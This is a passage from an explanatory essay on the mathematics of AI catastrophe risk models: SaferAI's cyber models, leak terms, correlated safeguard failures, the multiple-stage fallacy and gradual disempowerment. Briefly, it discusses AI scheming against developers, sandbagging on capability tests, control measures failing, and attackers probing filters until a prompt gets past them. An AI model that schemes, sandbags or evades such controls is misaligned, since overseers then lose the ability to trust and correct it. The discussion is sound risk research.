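The numbers are invented, and the error in the table is large only when the exponent is close to 1. But the error doesn't depend on absurdly large losses. If the exponent is 1.2 and no attack can cost more than $10 billion, attacks that cost more than $20 million still make up 46% of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably does have a fat tail, in which case they say their method probably underestimates the total risk.

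Working only with averages also hides the chance of extreme losses. The models calculate the probability that *expected* annual damage exceeds some amount. In the summary of their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say the method can support claims about the probability that annual damage itself exceeds that amount, which is a different quantity. Suppose the only risk is a $100 billion attack, known to have a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is exactly $100 million a year. A model that tracks only this average would give a zero chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion, although the chance of actually losing more than $1 billion is one in 1,000.

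The standard remedy is to nest random draws, with an outer draw that picks a value for the average and inner draws that pick individual attacks around it. Murray and colleagues say their models could be extended this way, but they have not done so.

### Human and simulated experts differ about the tail

Murray and colleagues compared the tails of the human and simulated results for ransomware against smaller companies, the only scenario with human estimates. They rescaled each set of results by its median and the width of its middle half, to compare only the shapes of the distributions. The tail of the human results grew fatter as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen an AI system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The tail of the simulated experts' results showed no clear pattern, and those results stayed closer to the median.

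The other eight scenarios, which rely on simulated experts, include two attacks on power grids, where an extreme outcome could be very expensive. The overall spread of results widened with AI capability in almost all the models, so the simulated experts' estimates reflected some extra uncertainty. But if those estimates treat the tail as they did in the ransomware scenario, the models will be least informative about extreme outcomes in the scenarios where such outcomes matter most.

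The human tail isn't necessarily accurate either. It comes from the experts' uncertainty about averages and their disagreement with each other, so a fat tail here doesn't mean that losses themselves have a fat tail. Nine experts who agreed on the average would produce a narrow range of results even if the damage from individual attacks varied enormously.

A scenario's description can limit how much damage estimators consider. In the larger power grid scenario, a state's hackers switch off about 30 substations, and around a million customers lose power. The attackers want to do billions of dollars of damage, but not so much that the victim is certain to retaliate. Estimators could still allow for an attack that goes further than planned, though the description gives them little reason to consider one.

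### Attacks that are not on the list

Choosing scenarios partly by how common they have been favours those that resemble the past. For example, the modellers dropped one combination, hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, as unrealistic. That is reasonable without AI, but one of the main ways AI could increase risk is by giving unskilled people the abilities of skilled ones. The filter therefore removes some of the cases in which AI would make the most difference.

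Two pairs of scenarios test part of this question by giving the same kind of attacker a small target and a large one. The ransomware models showed no clear sign that AI would help criminals move on to larger companies, and the power grid models gave mixed results. However, the attackers in both pairs are already skilled.

Multiplying a baseline by a factor also fails for new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If this never happens today, the baseline is zero, and so is any multiple of it. Somebody would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts from scratch, which Murray and colleagues consider a different problem from the one their models address. They say risk modelling would need another approach for attacks that nobody has thought of.

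The list of harms is also incomplete. The models count only economic damage, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people. In one scenario, criminals steal passwords and sell them. The model counts the harm if buyers use the passwords for ransomware, but leaves out other possible uses.

### When the missing routes outweigh the listed ones

A leak term can allow for the missing causes. Suppose a disaster can happen by three independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and that everything else has a combined probability ℓ. Then

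P(disaster) = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Murray and colleagues, who set ℓ to zero, acknowledge that they have not included every possible route.

Suppose the three listed routes have yearly probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, and the leak term is 1%. The listed routes total 0.6%, but the true figure is 1.6%. One defence fixes specific weaknesses and halves the probability of each listed route. A more general defence, such as keeping good backups, reduces the probability of every route by 40%, listed or not.

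| | Estimate with no leak term | Estimate with a leak term of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 0.60% | 1.59% |
| Specific defence | 0.30% | 1.30% |
| General defence | 0.36% | 0.96% |

Without the leak term, the specific defence looks better and appears to remove half the risk. With the leak term, it removes less than a fifth, and the general defence is clearly better. Setting the leak term to zero therefore favours defences against the attacks that modellers thought of.

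Any value for the leak term other than zero would be partly a guess. Setting it to zero also does less harm within an attack than the example may suggest, because experts who estimate a whole stage, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, can allow for methods that nobody has named. Murray and colleagues recognise that splitting a stage into specific methods loses this advantage, and they often leave stages whole when they know little about how the attackers work. But these estimates don't cover the risk from scenarios that the model leaves out.

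### Where the benchmarks end

The models can also only account for AI capability up to a limit. All systems that solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench get the same risk estimate, even if one is far more capable than another.

Converting benchmark results into estimates is rough even below the benchmark's ceiling. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of in October 2025 came from an OpenAI coding system that had found five flaws. The modellers had ranked the flaws from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. They then added up the ranks starting from 1, stopping before the total passed 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would bring the total to 120, so they treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. This estimate included 12 flaws the system had missed and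 excluded the three hardest it had found, numbers 29, 35 and 41.

Other errors partly offset each other. Giving the system three attempts at each task overstates its ability, but the public ranking did not yet include newer systems, so it understates how capable the best AI was at the time.

Scores were already rising fast when the modellers set these levels. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 55% of the 37 tasks that its developer, Anthropic, ran. The best AI systems of late 2026 are much better at hacking than either. Modellers can raise the ceiling by adding harder benchmarks, but then they have to ask the experts new questions, which is the slowest part of the work.

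### Are the models good enough for their purpose?

Murray and colleagues can reply that they built the models to compare defences and to show where better evidence would help. This is a good answer when an error affects every option equally. For example, if the models' estimate of average damage per attack is half the true value, they will still correctly rank two defences that each reduce the number of attacks.

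That answer is weaker when the defences act on different parts of the distribution. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1.2, stopping every attack above $20 million would save $3.3 million per attempted attack, and stopping half of all attacks at random would save $3 million. An expert who thinks only of attacks below $20 million will value the first defence at nothing and the second at $1.4 million, so leaving out the larger attacks reverses the ranking, as with the leak term.

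Murray and colleagues report that experts suggested entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-powered worm, a program that spreads by itself. They accept that their selection is biased against such scenarios, but argue that these are probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That argument was reasonable in December 2025, when they published the method, but those 12 months are now over, and the models are supposed to remain usable as AI improves.

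A short horizon also helps less with rare disasters than it seems to. A $100 billion disaster that happens once a century on average adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss, whether the model covers one year or a hundred. The shorter period only makes people less likely to see the disaster and correct the model.

Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tails separately. In the Pareto example, an analyst could estimate ordinary and extreme attacks in turn:

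97.3% × $2.8 million + 2.7% × $120 million ≈ $6 million

The difficult number is the $120 million, the average cost of an attack above the $20 million threshold. Statisticians often estimate it by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above a threshold u. The probability that such a loss exceeds y is

(1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the fatness of the tail. Losses exceed the threshold by β/(1 − ξ) on average, so small errors matter most when ξ is near 1, just as they do for R in a cascade. In this example β is $16.7 million and ξ is 0.83, which gives an average excess of $100 million. Raising ξ to 0.9 increases it to $167 million.

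An analyst with enough incident records could try this for common crimes such as ransomware, but there is no loss data to fit for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Writing disasters for insurers to price

The US government's terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time of day, amount of explosive and radioactive material, and wind direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how often each might happen and how much it would cost.

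They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that God alone knows. Each new story moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. In the mathematical model, catastrophes of type k arrive at random at an average rate of λₖ a year and cost ξₖ on average (this ξ is a cost, unrelated to the fatness of a tail). The expected loss is λₖξₖ a year. An analyst who does not speculate might still notice that type of catastrophe, with probability πₖ. Compared with the speculators' estimate, this analyst's error is on average

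the sum of (πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ over all the imagined types

Suppose the speculators imagine a $20 billion disaster that happens once a century and a $500 billion disaster that happens once in 1,000 years. These add $200 million and $500 million a year to the expected loss, or $700 million in total. If the other analyst has a 50% chance of noticing the first and a 10% chance of noticing the second, their estimate will be too low by an average of $550 million a year, with $100 million from the first disaster and $450 million from the second.

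This formula is nearly true by definition, because an estimate that leaves something out will be too low by the amount left out. It measures the error against the speculators' estimate rather than the truth, so if the speculators are ten times too high, the other analyst's supposed error will be inflated too. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero. They acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked without a real catastrophe.

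The mathematics only partly handles fat tails. Carpenter and colleagues require the average loss to be finite, which excludes the infinite expected losses of the dismal theorem but allows the Pareto example. However, their formulas for the uncertainty of the estimates use the variance of losses, which is infinite for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or less.

The proposal's best feature is that it separates writers from underwriters. Writers who invent disasters all day may come to think them likely, while an underwriter can read the same story and judge its probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have speculated at length may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined.

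The Atlanta question is a precedent for only half of the task, because insurers answering it estimate losses but not probability. The details that help an insurer estimate the damage make the probability harder to state. A bomb on that corner at that hour has practically no chance of going off, so the underwriter has to estimate the frequency of a wider class of attacks, and the answer depends on how widely they define that class. Carpenter and colleagues offer a procedure rather than estimates, and suggest that trying it is the best way to find out whether it works.

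### A threshold with nothing to measure

A system can also produce extreme losses when it crosses a threshold, with no warning in its earlier record of how large they will be. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes this with a single number, α, which might represent the computing power used in training or how independently an AI system acts. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss until α passes a critical value, at which point the safe state disappears and the loss becomes large.

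Perrier assumes that the loss above the threshold grows as a power of the overshoot, the amount by which α exceeds the critical value. In the simplest version, the loss is proportional to the overshoot, so losses have the same kind of tail as overshoots. The tail is thin if very large overshoots are as rare as under a bell curve, and fat if overshoots follow a Pareto distribution. In this version, crossing the threshold produces fat-tailed losses only if the modeller assumes a fat tail for α.

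The central theorem has a more basic problem, which is that one of its assumptions contradicts the power law Perrier uses to get a Pareto-like tail. The theorem assumes that the overshoot needed to cause a loss of a given size shrinks towards zero as the loss grows, which would make the chance of an extreme loss nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. Under the power law, the required overshoot grows with the loss.

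The example equation does not produce the sudden jump either. The ball rests on a landscape given by x³ − αx, where x is the state of the system and the critical value of α is zero. The only stable resting place, x = √(α/3), moves smoothly away from zero as α rises above zero. When α is negative, there is no resting place, so the system has no safe state to leave.

A corrected version could still be useful if someone found a measurable quantity that behaves like α, because regulators could then try to keep that quantity well below the threshold. Perrier calls the model a toy, uses no data and leaves open what α represents, so analysts cannot yet use it to estimate how close any real AI system is to a threshold or how much damage crossing one would do.

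## What goes wrong when AI risk models treat linked events as independent?

An analyst who treats linked events as independent will get the wrong answer, which may be too low or too high depending on how the events combine. An attack may need all its steps to succeed, and a set of safeguards fails only if all of them fail, but an attacker with several routes needs only one to work.

### Steps that must all succeed

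Suppose an AI catastrophe requires four steps, and you give each a 40% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. But suppose your real uncertainty is about how capable AI systems will become. In half of the possible worlds they are very capable and each step has a 70% chance, while in the other half each step has a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 40%, but the chance of all four is now

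½ × 0.7⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = 12%

which is nearly five times as high.

Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step happens, there is an 87.5% chance that you are in one of the dangerous worlds, so the later steps become more likely.

| Step | Ignoring the earlier steps | Given that the earlier steps happened |
|---|---|---|
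| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 40% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 40% | 69.8% |
| All four | 2.6% | 12% |

Carlsmith's six premises and the attack stages in SaferAI's cyber models both have this conditional form, so neither assumes that the steps are independent. An error enters only if the people giving the estimates don't update enough on the earlier steps. Someone who raises the probabilities of the last three steps only to 50% will get 5% instead of 12%, and can't detect the error from the equations.

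Updating properly is hard because an expert estimating the eighth stage of a cyberattack has to picture an attacker who has already got through seven, and who is therefore probably more skilled than the average attacker at the start, or facing a weaker target. Murray and colleagues make the task harder by asking for one probability per type of step, even if the attacker has to take that step several times. For example, suppose an intruder has to move from one computer to another three times. If each move has a 60% chance of success, treating the moves as independent gives a 22% chance that all three succeed. But a trick that works once will often work again, and if the second and third moves each have a 95% chance, the overall chance is 54%. An expert who gives a single figure can allow for this, but only by doing the calculation in their head.

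### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the following March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

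Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, described an error he called the multiple-stage fallacy. People list the stages on the way to an outcome, multiply their probabilities and get a number that is too small. This happens because they don't raise the probability of later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 100% for fear of sounding overconfident. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 60%, but someone who puts each step at 80% will get 11%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps.

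Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 steps to estimate how likely cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, was to work. Kaufman replied that his estimates were already conditional, and that the alternative routes people had suggested were much less likely than the main one. He also wanted to see more examples of the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

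One surprising election is weak evidence against the method, because anyone who gives fifty events a 2% chance each should expect one of them to happen. Yudkowsky's better argument is psychological, that imagining Trump has won the first four stages changes your beliefs less than watching it happen. Another commenter applied this to cryonics. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. That would change most of the later estimates too, and hardly anyone can rework 30 probabilities to account for it.

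A small survey gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people about six steps similar to Carlsmith's, and also asked them directly for the probability that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming someone builds human-level AI.

| | Direct estimate | Product of the six steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

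Splitting the question into steps lowered the answer by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. Even this gap may exaggerate the problem, because the right-hand column multiplies the group's average answer for each step. If pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every step, the product of the averages will be too low even when each person's answers are consistent. Bates also admits some questions were ambiguous. Still, the comparison takes little effort, and anyone who multiplies a chain of estimates should probably ask for the direct estimate too.

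### Safeguards that must all fail

A company might protect a dangerous AI system with five safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, a filter on user requests, a filter on the system's answers, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and staff review. If each fails 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all five fail together one time in 100,000.

Nuclear engineers learned long ago to distrust this kind of calculation. Backup pumps often come from the same factory and get their maintenance from the same crew, so a single mistake can disable all of them. A simple correction, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every component at once. If each fails with probability p, then approximately

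P(all n fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p at 10% and β at 5%, this gives:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

All five safeguards now fail together about one time in 200, which is 500 times as often as when we assume their failures are independent. The fourth and fifth safeguards do almost nothing to reduce this risk, and a sixth would do even less, but cutting the shared causes from 5% of failures to 1% would reduce it to about one in 1,000.

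In the best-known case, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the power grid on 11 March 2011, and its backup diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which was prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Twelve of the 13 generators stopped working, many because water flooded the basements that housed them or their electrical equipment. The thirteenth, which was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, kept two reactors safe, but three others melted down. If each generator had failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of losing twelve or more would have been less than one in 10²².

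A β estimated from ordinary records of faulty parts and botched repairs would not have predicted this, because those records include no tsunamis. An analyst had to consider flooding separately and work out which equipment it would reach.

Several AI safeguards may run on similar language models, which would give them an obvious common cause of failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found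 that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

These measurements don't give a β for safeguards. Two models that choose the same wrong answer to an exam question may still miss different attacks, and the models in both studies are now old. But attackers make the problem worse for safeguards than it is for pumps, because an attacker, unlike a flood, can search for a shared weakness by trying prompts until one gets past every filter.

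A safeguard's failure can also share a cause with the danger it guards against. Fabien Roger, who works on AI safety, gives the example of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Developers hope to prevent scheming by training the system well, and to limit the damage with separate controls if training fails. Multiplying the probability of scheming by the overall probability that the controls fail would probably understate the risk of both happening. A scheming system is probably cleverer and subtler than its developers thought. They have probably also misunderstood something important about its training, and the same misunderstanding may have weakened the controls.

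Suppose that 80% of the time the developers understand their system well, and scheming and control failure each have a 5% chance. The other 20% of the time they don't, and each has a 30% chance. Both average 10%, so multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance that both happen. The true probability is 2%, because controls fail 20% of the time when the system is scheming. An estimator can avoid this error by asking how well the controls would work if we found out tomorrow that the system was scheming, instead of how well they would work against a hypothetical schemer if our other beliefs stayed the same.

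### One mistake in every model

SaferAI's models all rely on the same two benchmarks for information about AI capabilities. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, all the estimates will be too low at once. The testers might give the system poor tools or too little time, or the system might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that including this possibility would create a "massive common cause" of underestimation across every risk model, and that it would matter more than any other parameter. Their published models assume that the tests are accurate.

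The error would also compound within each model. If an AI system is better than its test scores suggest, it may increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success. Raising all three by 50% multiplies the expected damage by about 3.4.

Suppose nine scenarios have equal estimated risks, and each has a 20% chance that the tests missed something important, which would make its true risk three times the estimate. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that the true total is at least double the estimate is about 2%. If a single mistake would affect all nine scenarios, the chance is 20%. The expected total is 40% above the estimate in both cases, but independent mistakes partly average out across scenarios, while adding more scenarios provides no protection against a shared one.

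The simulated experts pose a similar problem because all five are the same language model playing different characters. Murray and colleagues found that they disagree less than the human experts do, which could reflect genuine agreement or characters that are too alike. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of all five is about as informative as 1.2 independent experts. If the model tends to guess low, that bias would also affect all eight scenarios that rely on it.

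### Profitable attacks attract attackers

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure correlations between the factors in their models, although more criminals would presumably attack if attacks were more likely to succeed.

Suppose there may be 10 or 30 criminal groups, and the success rate may be 5% or 15%, with each value equally likely. If each group makes one attempt, then:

| How the two factors are linked | Expected successful attacks |
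|---|---|
| No link | 2.0 |
| High success rates attract more groups | 2.5 |
| More groups provoke better defences | 1.5 |

A model that multiplies the averages gives 2.0 in all three cases, which is right for the first, too low for the second and too high for the third.

When SaferAI presented its work on the forum LessWrong, Roger raised both links in the comments. Roger suggested that the number of attacks would rise sharply if an attack became very profitable, and that defenders who were losing a lot of money would invest in better defences, so further attacks would achieve less and less. Roger thought it would be more accurate to show experts the AI system and ask them directly how much damage to expect.

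Jakub Krys, who helped write SaferAI's cyber report, agreed that both effects exist. He called treating the parameters as independent a limiting assumption, and said the models' biggest drawback for now was probably that they are static. But he doubted that a direct estimate would handle these effects better. Experts had told SaferAI that narrow questions were easier to think about. With a broad question, two experts may give different numbers only because they have different attacks in mind.

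Roger was not persuaded that narrow questions also make it easier for experts to agree. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and this disagreement does not show in the published model because it combines them in only one way. He also thought that independence mattered less than whether the model included everything that could greatly change the answer. For example, defenders might use AI to find flaws in their own software, or governments might step in if losses became very high.

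Roger makes the stronger case on feedback, because answers to narrow questions can't make up for a term missing from the equation. But Krys is more persuasive on usefulness, since a single figure for total damage doesn't show defenders which stage of an attack to block. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and check the detailed ones against the direct ones, but it hasn't yet had the time or the money to pay the experts.

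The cascade formula shows roughly how much feedback could matter. Suppose AI raises criminals' profits by 10%, and each 10% rise in profits attracts 5% more attacks, which raise profits by another 5%, and so on. R is then 0.5, and the total rise is 10% × 1/(1 − 0.5), or 20%. If defenders also respond to each 10% rise by cutting profits by 8%, R becomes −0.3 and the total rise is only 7.7%. A static model gives 10% in both cases. Nobody has measured either response well, and their timing also matters. If criminals react within weeks and hospitals take years to replace their computers, losses could temporarily rise well above their eventual level.

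SaferAI could have linked the factors with copulas, as the rating agencies did with loan defaults. Krys explained that experts would have to estimate another number for each link, and that a bad estimate might do more harm than leaving the link out. The ransomware model's ten factors make 45 pairs, and each expert was already giving about 50 estimates.

This worry is reasonable, but leaving out a correlation amounts to estimating it at zero. For some pairs, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, zero is probably a worse guess than almost any small positive number. A modeller could add one or two of these correlations without asking anyone to estimate 45. Even a good copula would solve only part of the problem. It can make high profits and many attackers occur together, but it doesn't represent change over time, so it can't show a wave of attacks this year leading to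 better defences the next.

### When links make the risk smaller

Links between events can also make a catastrophe less likely. When an attacker has several paths to the same goal, Murray and colleagues treat the paths as independent, except that they calculate any shared stage only once. But paths with no shared stage can still be linked, for example because a careless company may leave all of them unprotected. For a given chance of success on each path, this kind of link lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, because the paths tend to succeed or fail together.

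Suppose there are five paths into a company, each with a 20% chance of success on average. In the linked version, a quarter of companies are careless, and each path has a 50% chance of success at those companies and 10% at the rest.

| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| At least one path works | 67% | 55% |
| At least three work | 6% | 13% |
| All five work | 0.03% | 0.8% |

The link makes a break-in less likely, because the successes cluster at the careless companies, where the attacker needed only one. A model that assumes independence therefore overstates the risk if a single break-in does all the damage, but understates it if the damage grows faster than the number of successes. For example, with the same probabilities for attacks on five hospitals in one city, the link makes it about 24 times as likely that all five shut down at once and patients have nowhere to go.

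Bates makes a different argument for lower risk, based on uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. If a catastrophe needs six steps, one nearly impossible step makes the whole chain nearly impossible. Suppose each step has a 25% chance of being nearly impossible. If the steps are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them is. Bates applied this reasoning to the survey answers, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study the chance of alien life. This gave a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe, and a better than even chance that the risk is below 3%.

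The mechanism is real, but it doesn't lower the expected risk. Suppose that nine possible worlds in ten have a 1% risk of catastrophe and the tenth has a 91% risk. The risk in a typical world is 1%, but you don't know which world you are in, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10%. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds. In this example that mean comes to about 2%, and an insurer who charged 2% would expect to lose money. In the survey, the average answers multiply to 18.7%. If the steps are independent, replacing each average with a range of values that has the same average doesn't change that expected risk.

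Bates points out that a 1.6% risk would still be worth a lot of effort to reduce, and that a pessimist could read the same result as a warning that the dangerous worlds are *very* dangerous. The essay's most useful advice is that if the risk is either tiny or enormous, research that helps determine which, such as work on how hard it is to make AI systems safe, is worth more than another estimate of the average.

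The claim that most worlds are safe also depends on how the steps are linked. If a single fact determines whether all six steps are nearly impossible or none are, the chance of a safe world falls from 82% to 25%, and the expected risk rises.

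## Which AI catastrophes have no single chain of steps to multiply?

SaferAI's method needs something that sets off a chain of events, such as a criminal group launching an attack. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for more diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption.

Suppose AI puts ten million people out of work over fifteen years, and their anger helps elect a government that ignores the courts. A modeller using the cyber equation would need to know how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed, but this scenario has no attackers. Thousands of employers each make an ordinary business decision, no single layoff decides the election, and the new government's policies affect later layoffs.

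In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies that somebody poses the threat. Chin classes the gradual loss of control over AI as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents, but the diagram of it is a single flowchart in which capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs and they can no longer afford to live. Chin attaches no probabilities to the arrows, which is wise because multiplying them would leave out the feedback that makes the risk non-linear.

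### Many small disruptions and one trigger

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent AI system causes an abrupt, unchecked disaster that reaches every part of society. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each do limited damage to some part of society. These harms interact and weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

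*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and insecure household devices give attackers a way into larger networks. Then a cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, nobody believes official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

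The simple cascade formula shows why such a build-up is easy to miss. Suppose each failure in society causes R further failures on average, R starts at 0.5, and each AI disruption raises it by 0.05.

| Disruptions so far | R | Expected total failures per initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 20 |

An analyst who assessed each of the nine disruptions separately, against the original society, would find that each adds about 0.2 failures, and would expect all nine to add about 2. Together they add 18. The same power cut causes 2 failures before the disruptions and 20 after all nine, so an analyst who knew the exact probability of the power cut could still get the risk wrong by a factor of ten.

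Chin's historical parallel is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when one large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading programs and almost $1 trillion of American share value disappeared in minutes. Traders had spent years handing the market over to those programs, so the crash is a good example of slow build-up and sudden failure, though prices rebounded within half an hour.

Recovery is the weak point of the accumulative argument too. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without taking humanity with them, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, as Covid showed. Covid did disrupt economies almost everywhere within months, which supports the point about connection, but most of them were growing again within a year or two. The 2040 story needs a collapse that nobody can repair, which Kasirzadeh asserts more than explains.

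Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage, because it points regulators to the connections they should monitor. That is a reason to monitor them, but it doesn't make their combined effect predictable. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which warning signs would show that society was approaching one.

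### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that may not need a trigger at all. In their account no AI system has to seek power, and each one can do roughly what its users ask. The argument goes like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, workers earn about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.
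2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including management. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. Young people who expect this train for fewer jobs, which speeds up the change.
3. As wages disappear, people have less money to spend and nothing to withhold in a strike. Companies increasingly produce for whoever still has money, which may mean other AI-run companies.
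4. Governments collect taxes from AI profits instead of wages. They also need fewer human soldiers, police officers and clerks, all of whom can refuse an order. They therefore lose much of their reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content.
5. Culture changes as well. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems can keep spreading it without human followers.
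6. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws make them wealthier.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government replaced lost wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, the problem would move elsewhere. Citizens would depend on the state for their income at a time when it no longer relied on them for revenue.

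"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may become much richer while losing control over society's direction. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. A model that tracks only GDP would count both versions as success.

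### Would institutions adapt?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that both accounts contain only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out how people fight back. Strikes, new political parties, religious movements and plain dislike of AI could all slow or reverse the change. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of technology opening a door to argue that people decide whether to use what technology may make possible.

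Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and give reasons to expect it to fail, but they don't estimate how strong it would be, and the total loss depends on that. Nobody has measured the strength of resistance or how much further loss each loss causes, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that R, the further influence people lose for each percentage point lost, is 0.8 points. An initial loss of 1 point then grows to 5. If resistance wins back 0.5 points for each point lost, R falls to 0.3 and the total loss is only 1.4 points.

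Adding resistance to the model would not necessarily make the future look safer. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, possibly before the AI arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. A model without conflict may therefore exaggerate the loss of influence and still understate the danger.

The best historical evidence for the mechanism comes from "rentier states", which Kulveit and colleagues cite. These states live largely on oil or similar income instead of taxes, and they tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway fits this pattern poorly, since it earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy. Its democracy was already well established when the oil money arrived, which suggests that the order of events matters. But Norway also kept taxing and employing its people, so its history doesn't show what happens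 when a state needs almost none of them.

Human influence is hard for both sides to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular culture that humans produce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but only as shorthand. It also notes that permanent disempowerment requires losing both influence and every realistic way to regain it. A low score today would be evidence that influence had been lost, but not that it was impossible to regain.

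Studies of individual users don't fill the gap either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people using chatbots can lose their grip on their own beliefs, values and actions. It suggests a link to the larger problem, in which teams of people and AI produce work that no longer reflects human values but outcompete people working alone. Private habits could then shape the economy. This link is still a hypothesis, and a count of troubling conversations is weak evidence of whether a whole society could recover its influence.

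### One fault in many places

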